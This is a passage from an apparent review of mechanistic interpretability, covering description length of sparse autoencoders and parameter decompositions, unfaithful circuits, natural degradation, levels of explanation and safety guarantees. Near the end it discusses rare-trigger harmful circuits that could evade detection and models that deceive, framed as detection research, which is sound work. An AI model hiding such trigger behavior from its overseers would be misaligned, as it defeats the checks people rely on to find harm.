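Activations can be compressed too. A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation pattern as a list of active features and their values. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde et al., 2024) proposed judging autoencoders by the length of this description. Identifying which k of G features are active takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from G.

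A description can be longer even when it uses fewer active features. Suppose each active feature's value takes 6 bits. With a dictionary of 1,000 features and 20 active, it takes 138 bits to identify the active features and 120 to give their values, or 258 in total. With a million features and only 15 active, the values take 90 bits, but identifying the features takes 259, or 349 in total. A researcher who looked only at the number of active features would prefer the second dictionary, although its descriptions are longer even before we count the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

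By the same accounting, units larger than a single direction can give shorter descriptions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups the directions in a dictionary for image models into blocks that switch on together. Choosing 5 blocks of four directions from 250 blocks takes 33 bits, compared with 138 bits for choosing 20 separate directions from 1,000. Blocks are less flexible, so a fair comparison has to hold the reconstruction error fixed. In that comparison, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block, and the best block size fell as the dictionary grew.

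A short description of activations is not necessarily a short description of the computation that produced them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of weights. They minimize the length of the description of the weights used on each input as a stand-in for the length of the description of the computation, and they know of no good general measure of how simple a component is.

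### How much behavior the units reproduce

The original language model has a loss of 2.71. Its decomposed version has a loss of 2.72 with all the rank-one pieces fully on, and 2.94 with only the pieces that matter at each position. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the short description loses a good deal of what the model learned. Multipliers found by searching for the most harmful values do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

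Transcoders can do better than the parameter pieces, but only under the conditions they were trained for. Researchers can feed each transcoder either the original activations or the activations as altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. One set trained on original activations raised the loss by 0.18 when tested on them. Transcoders trained this way raised it by about 3 when tested on the altered activations. The parameter pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in either setting. Apparently the transcoders had learned to produce the right output in one setting without learning what each MLP computes.

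Gao and colleagues' circuits can reproduce the chosen behavior to almost any accuracy with enough edges. But each circuit covers a single choice between two tokens, so 20 of them explain very little of what the model can do.

### Predicting the effect of changes

If the units are real, someone who understands them should be able to predict the effect of a change. The best example comes from the bracket-counting circuit, which averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A long nested list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model treat the list as if it were not nested. Long lists caused this error in both the circuit and the complete model. They also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

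Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's activation for quote type and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

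Parameter pieces have passed some tests of this kind. One piece in an attention layer seemed to direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Deleting it greatly reduced that attention, while deleting the other pieces of the same table changed little. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as :) so that it writes an "o" next, making a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They admit they picked an easy case. In a small hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, training improved after the author restricted it to one piece whose label mentioned only German.

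Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short rule can predict when a single weight matters. They had a language model write the rule, then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule restores most of the performance lost by removing the weight, while its opposite restores little. Rules held up reliably on ten new samples of text for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training evidently makes single weights more meaningful, but most still have no short rule.

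### Whether different runs agree

Different runs of parameter decomposition agree only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from five random starting points and matched each piece to the closest one in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the matches averaged 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write. Untrained pieces scored 0.13. A whole piece matches only if both directions do, and the average for whole pieces was 0.28.

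Transcoders trained to reproduce each MLP's output scored 0.81 for agreement, while those trained on the model's final output scored 0.44, so agreement depends heavily on the training target. It can also depend on the measure, since Borobia and colleagues found very few matches between sparse autoencoders with different random starts.

Curvature directions hardly vary between runs because they are calculated rather than found by a search. Singular vectors are also calculated, but they differ from curvature directions, so repeatable units aren't necessarily the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether the pieces reflect what the network does.

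### The shortest description and the network's own

The main objection to all these methods is that the shortest description depends on the language one describes things in, and needn't be the one the network uses. A researcher chooses the language by deciding which parts are allowed and what each costs. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues merge rank-one pieces into larger components to minimize

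Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α·r_i)

where s_i is how often component i is active, r_i is its rank, k is the number of components, and α sets the price of complexity. Take two pieces that are active equally often. With 10,000 components, merging them shortens the description if α is below about 60 when they coincide 90 percent of the time, and below about 6.6 when they coincide half the time. With α at 5, both pairs would merge, while with α at 20 only the first would. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and mostly studied the unmerged pieces.

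Information theory shows that, for general-purpose programming languages, the choice of language changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translator between them. But a translator could easily be longer than the difference in length between two rival explanations, and the bound doesn't apply to a list of neurons or rank-one pieces, which isn't a general-purpose language. Sparsity alone may not decide between languages either. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide.

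The second half of the objection is more serious, because there are examples of it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, on a small logical network whose steps were known. The transcoders reproduced the network's behavior but replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step shortcuts.

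Something similar happened in the decomposed language model, which gives a probability of 0.547 to the bracket that closes "< u , v". The smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction with all the others off had 14 members. This set failed completely when a search for harmful multipliers turned some of the other pieces partly on. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on circuits found by other methods. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main results and argues that their circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues did show that deleting a circuit's nodes from the complete model severely harms performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that it uses them as the circuit does. Gao and colleagues agree that freezing the other nodes at their averages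 is an imperfect test.

Defenders of parameter decomposition reply that the components must add up to the network's weights and run in its architecture. The components used on a given input must also still work when any combination of the unused ones is switched on. This rules out the worst cheat, a separate component for every training example, because such components would interfere with one another when several were on.

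The decomposition still fails under a long enough search for harmful multipliers. Perfect resistance wouldn't be ideal either, because in a network with superposition, an adversary could add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused pieces until the output changed, and a sensible decomposition would then fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much resistance to require, but they suggest basing it on which deletions and edits people would realistically want to make, and on which inputs.

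## Whether one level is right for every purpose

The right level of description may depend on what people want to do with the description, and so may the amount of resistance to require of a decomposition. Closure permits a lattice of levels, and Hoel's later theory spreads causal emergence across several of them. If the choice depends on the purpose, there is no single correct level for weight noise to reveal.

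### Interpretation at a chosen precision

In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob argues that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision. An n-gram model, for example, predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the same two or three tokens in its training text. It is very crude, yet it accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large language model.

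N-gram circuits could explain most of a large language model's improvement in loss over an untrained transformer, and someone who found them would still know almost nothing about what makes the model useful. Suppose the untrained transformer has a loss of 10.8, as it would if it guessed among 50,000 equally likely tokens, while an n-gram model has a loss of 4 and the language model a loss of 2. The n-gram model then explains 77 percent of the improvement, but its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 55 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the language model. Even GPT-1, a very early language model, has a lower loss than an n-gram model.

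Vaintrob objects to the alternative goal of explaining everything that lowers the loss, because this would include memorization. Networks seem to need only some of their weight directions for general patterns, which leaves the others free to store individual training examples. Each stored example lowers the training loss slightly, so a researcher with this goal would have to explain every one.

Counting only what lowers the loss on new text excludes some memorization, but not all of it. Fans might post a line from an obscure story a few dozen times, so that it appears in both the training and test text. A circuit that recites the line would then lower the test loss, although few people would rank it with the model's knowledge of Paris. There is no sharp boundary between memorization and generalization, so the researcher has to choose one.

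### Degrading a network on purpose

Vaintrob proposes a way to vary the precision, called natural degradation. It has three steps:

1. Choose a loss somewhat higher than the trained network's.
2. Starting from the trained weights w*, take many small, partly random steps until the weights give about that loss.
3. Rerun the interpretability experiment on the network with these new weights.

The second step uses Langevin dynamics, the random wandering that Lau and colleagues use to estimate λ. Each step changes the weights by

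Δw = (ε/2)·[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + random noise with variance ε

where ε sets the step size and ∇L is the slope of the loss. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights toward lower loss, and the second pulls them back toward w*. Lowering β, or equivalently raising the temperature 1/β, weakens the first pull, so the loss settles at a higher value. From the formula for λ̂, the average increase is about λ̂/(nβ). If the estimate is 500 and we want to raise the loss by 0.1, we need nβ to be about 5,000.

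Because this noise is strongest where it does the least harm, Vaintrob expects it to remove circuits that lower the loss only slightly for each bit needed to specify them. Suppose a grammar circuit takes 1,000 bits and lowers the average loss by 0.01, while a memorized line takes 100 bits and lowers it by 0.0000001. The grammar circuit lowers the loss 10,000 times as much per bit, so the memorized line should disappear at a much lower temperature.

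Vaintrob's follow-up post, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, explains why researchers might study a degraded network. When they edit a network to isolate one behavior, its general performance usually drops. They may have found a real circuit, or they may have combined pieces of several circuits into something that only looks like one. Ideally, the edit would still have its effect in a degraded network but no longer harm general performance. That would be good evidence for a real circuit, because a good degradation should remove circuits without creating many new ones. Researchers could also add random noise or use an earlier copy from training, but these would remove different things. An early copy lacks whatever the network learned late, which may include its most general methods.

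No one seems to have published a run of the whole procedure. *Interpreting Complexity* comes closest. It trained a small classifier on handwritten digits with 10 percent of the training labels deliberately wrong, so the network had to memorize those images. As the weights drifted, the loss rose significantly more on the mislabeled images than on the others, as Vaintrob would predict. In a small transformer that had learned two kinds of arithmetic, the inputs whose losses rose and fell together formed different groups at different temperatures. However, the post is inconsistent about whether a higher temperature does more damage or less. The author also acknowledges doing no mechanistic analysis, so the results don't show whether any particular circuit survives.

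*Structural Inference* (2025) and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) use similar sampling to measure how closely a component, such as an attention head, is linked to the loss on particular tokens. That is a different experiment, but it suggests that the sampling step is practical. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that such samplers extract useful information about the region near the trained weights in models with up to about 100 million weights, although they have no theoretical guarantee of converging globally.

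Vaintrob has several doubts about the proposal. Loss may be a poor measure of precision, since some networks can lower it just by raising their highest scores, and fine-tuning changes it unpredictably. It's also unclear how far to raise the loss. Vaintrob first suggested the gap in loss between a model and a much stronger one, but later called such scales much too fine for most experiments.

The idea comes from physics, where heating a gas can break up its molecules but leave the atoms intact, because splitting a molecule takes much less energy than splitting an atom. Vaintrob doubts that circuits are so well separated and expects most of them to fade gradually and messily. A commenter added that two sampled networks with the same loss may differ in which circuits are damaged, so looking at only one might be misleading.

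### Details that matter for one effect and not another

Precision can't be the whole answer, because two equally precise explanations may be about different behaviors. The philosopher James Woodward ties the choice of level to the effect one wants to explain. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls detailed variables Y conditionally irrelevant to an effect E, given coarse variables X, if two conditions hold:

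- Changing X can change E, and so can changing Y.
- Once we fix X, no further change in Y that is compatible with that value of X makes any difference to E.

One example is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. Changing a target's shade from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but the exact shade makes no difference as long as the target stays red.

Causal closure concerns whether coarse variables predict their own future, while conditional irrelevance is relative to a particular effect, so details that are irrelevant to one effect can matter for another. Temperature and volume determine a gas's pressure almost regardless of where each molecule is, but explaining how much energy it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics. Woodward gives a similar example from biology in *Downward Causation and Levels*. The voltage across a neuron's membrane explains the overall shape of its electrical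 pulse, but not how the neuron's branches behave.

If a network answers "yes" whenever its logit for "yes" is higher than its logit for "no", the sign of the difference between the logits is enough to predict its answer. Explaining the network's confidence also requires the size of the difference. Differences of 0.1 and 3 both produce "yes", but the probability of "yes" is 52 percent when the difference is 0.1 and 95 percent when it is 3.

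The choice of level therefore depends on a purpose but isn't arbitrary. People choose which effect to explain, and the network determines which details matter to that effect. Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation loses nothing, not that it is better than the detailed one. A suitable coarse variable doesn't always exist. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea that some lower-level details may matter while others don't. An explanation of a language model might therefore have to combine a direction in activation space with a single super weight.

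Franklin-Hall (2016) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that criteria like Woodward's pick levels that are either too low or so high that the explanation is almost empty. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it. We could then use one variable, "the target is red or someone is tickling the pigeon", which covers both causes but explains very little. Woodward replies that these should be separate variables because we can change one without the other. For example, a blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling.

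The same reply counts against using "the output that will result" as a network's macro state. In a network that adds 3 and 4, we can change either number separately, and a single variable for the answer hides this. But the rule doesn't determine which intermediate variables to use instead.

### Different questions about the same system

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying anything that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in a form such as decimal or binary and follows steps such as carrying a digit. At the implementation level, gears or electronic circuits carry out those steps.

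In the pentagon network, the computational level is the task of reproducing five inputs that are rarely on together. The algorithm gives each input a direction and uses a threshold to remove interference. The implementation is the numbers in W and b. Rotating the pentagon changes the implementation but not the algorithm. The levels also constrain one another. Because h has only two entries, the algorithm can't give each of the five inputs its own entry.

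He and colleagues apply the scheme to deception. At the computational level, researchers would ask what determines whether a model lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how it represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and at the implementation level, which layers or heads hold those representations. In 2024, He and colleagues thought that most research was about implementation and that the computational level was relatively neglected. Their scheme makes it clearer what a study is claiming, but it doesn't help much with choosing units, because weights, neurons and attention heads all belong to the implementation level.

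Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue from levels of mechanism instead of Marr's levels. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and, in another, explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the search for one true decomposition and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A decomposition that is good for controlling a model's outputs may be poor for detecting deception. Greenspan and colleagues similarly say that relevance "is not an absolute notion", since a feature can matter for one class of behaviors and not for another.

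We can accept several decompositions without accepting all of them. A decomposition that predicts the wrong result of an intervention is a bad guide to that intervention, even if it is useful for other purposes.

### Starting from high-level representations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should start at a high level of abstraction. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. They argue that if such a short explanation captured the model's behavior, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

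Hendrycks and Hiscott point to mechanistic interpretability's poor record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task, and those neurons did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. When Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, a simple baseline did better. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

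One of their main arguments is that models often keep the same overall behavior after losing entire layers. They infer that how components are organized is more informative than the components themselves. But this is another inference from what models can tolerate losing, and removing one or two layers can severely damage long chains of reasoning.

The comparison with weather is also less helpful than it seems. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because, once they know variables such as temperature and pressure, the molecular details hardly affect the forecast. No one has shown that knowing a model's activation along a direction labeled "honesty" makes the rest of its activations similarly irrelevant. The argument about length is stronger against explaining an entire model than against explaining one behavior.

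Supporters of mechanistic interpretability deny that it has to start with the smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because mechanisms exist at many levels. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, and that coordinated strategies from the life sciences can provide this understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it makes sense to ask how faithful an explanation is to a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it an unproven assumption that networks contain such processes small enough for people to understand.

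For large models it largely is, but small models provide some examples. Knowing how the bracket-counting circuit averages its signal let Gao and colleagues predict that long lists would confuse the model, which a direction labeled "nested list" wouldn't have revealed. That work came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism. The two sides also disagree less about units than they seem to, since sparse autoencoders look for patterns across many neurons too. They disagree more about whether researchers need to know how such patterns arise and interact.

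### Average behavior and rare harm

Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the edge cases, where many of the risks arise. Their warning is about mechanistic explanations, but it applies at least as much to high-level ones. How serious the loss is depends on what the explanation is for.

Suppose a network computes a score

H = m + 0.01·(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀₀)

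and does something harmful if H reaches 3. Each b is either 1 or −1, and a coarse description keeps only m. If the signs of the b's are random, together they typically change H by about 0.1, so m alone predicts the network's average behavior well.

Ruling out harm can require more detail. The b's can add at most 1, so if m never exceeds 1.5, H never exceeds 2.5 and the coarse description is enough. But if m can reach 2.5, harm occurs at that value whenever at least 75 of the b's are positive. With random signs, this happens about once in 3.5 million cases, so it hardly affects any average. To rule it out, we need to know which b's can be positive together, a detail we would discard if we only needed accuracy on average.

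A guarantee of this kind is a universal claim over a bounded domain: for every input x in some set D, H(x) is below 3. One exception refutes it, and no random sample can prove it unless the sample covers all of D. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so testing them all is out of the question. A coarse prediction Ĥ can still support the guarantee if, for every x in D,

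|H(x) − Ĥ(x)| ≤ δ and Ĥ(x) < 3 − δ

A small average error isn't enough, because it can hide a large error on a single input.

The choice of D therefore affects the level too. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model will never do anything harmful, whatever a user types, partly because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough. A narrower claim might be that the model never responds to requests in a certain format by issuing a command on a certain list. If m stays below 2 for all such requests, we can ignore the b's again, because we need the finer detail only where the coarse bound is too loose.

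Woodward allows a weaker form of conditional irrelevance, in which the details make no difference for almost all of their values. This is reasonable for a gas, because the exceptional arrangements of molecules practically never occur. But people can search for the exceptional inputs to a language model and reuse any they find. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version of the guarantee they want is achievable. Only a strict version would rule out a rare harmful behavior, and it is an open question whether real networks permit one.

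Natural degradation would be a particularly poor way to look for such a behavior. A circuit that responds to a rare trigger hardly affects the average loss, so it could be among the first to disappear, and the degraded network might behave safely when the original doesn't. The order in which behaviors disappear could still help someone who already had a suspicious input, because they could check whether the model's response to it broke down as early as its responses to memorized examples.
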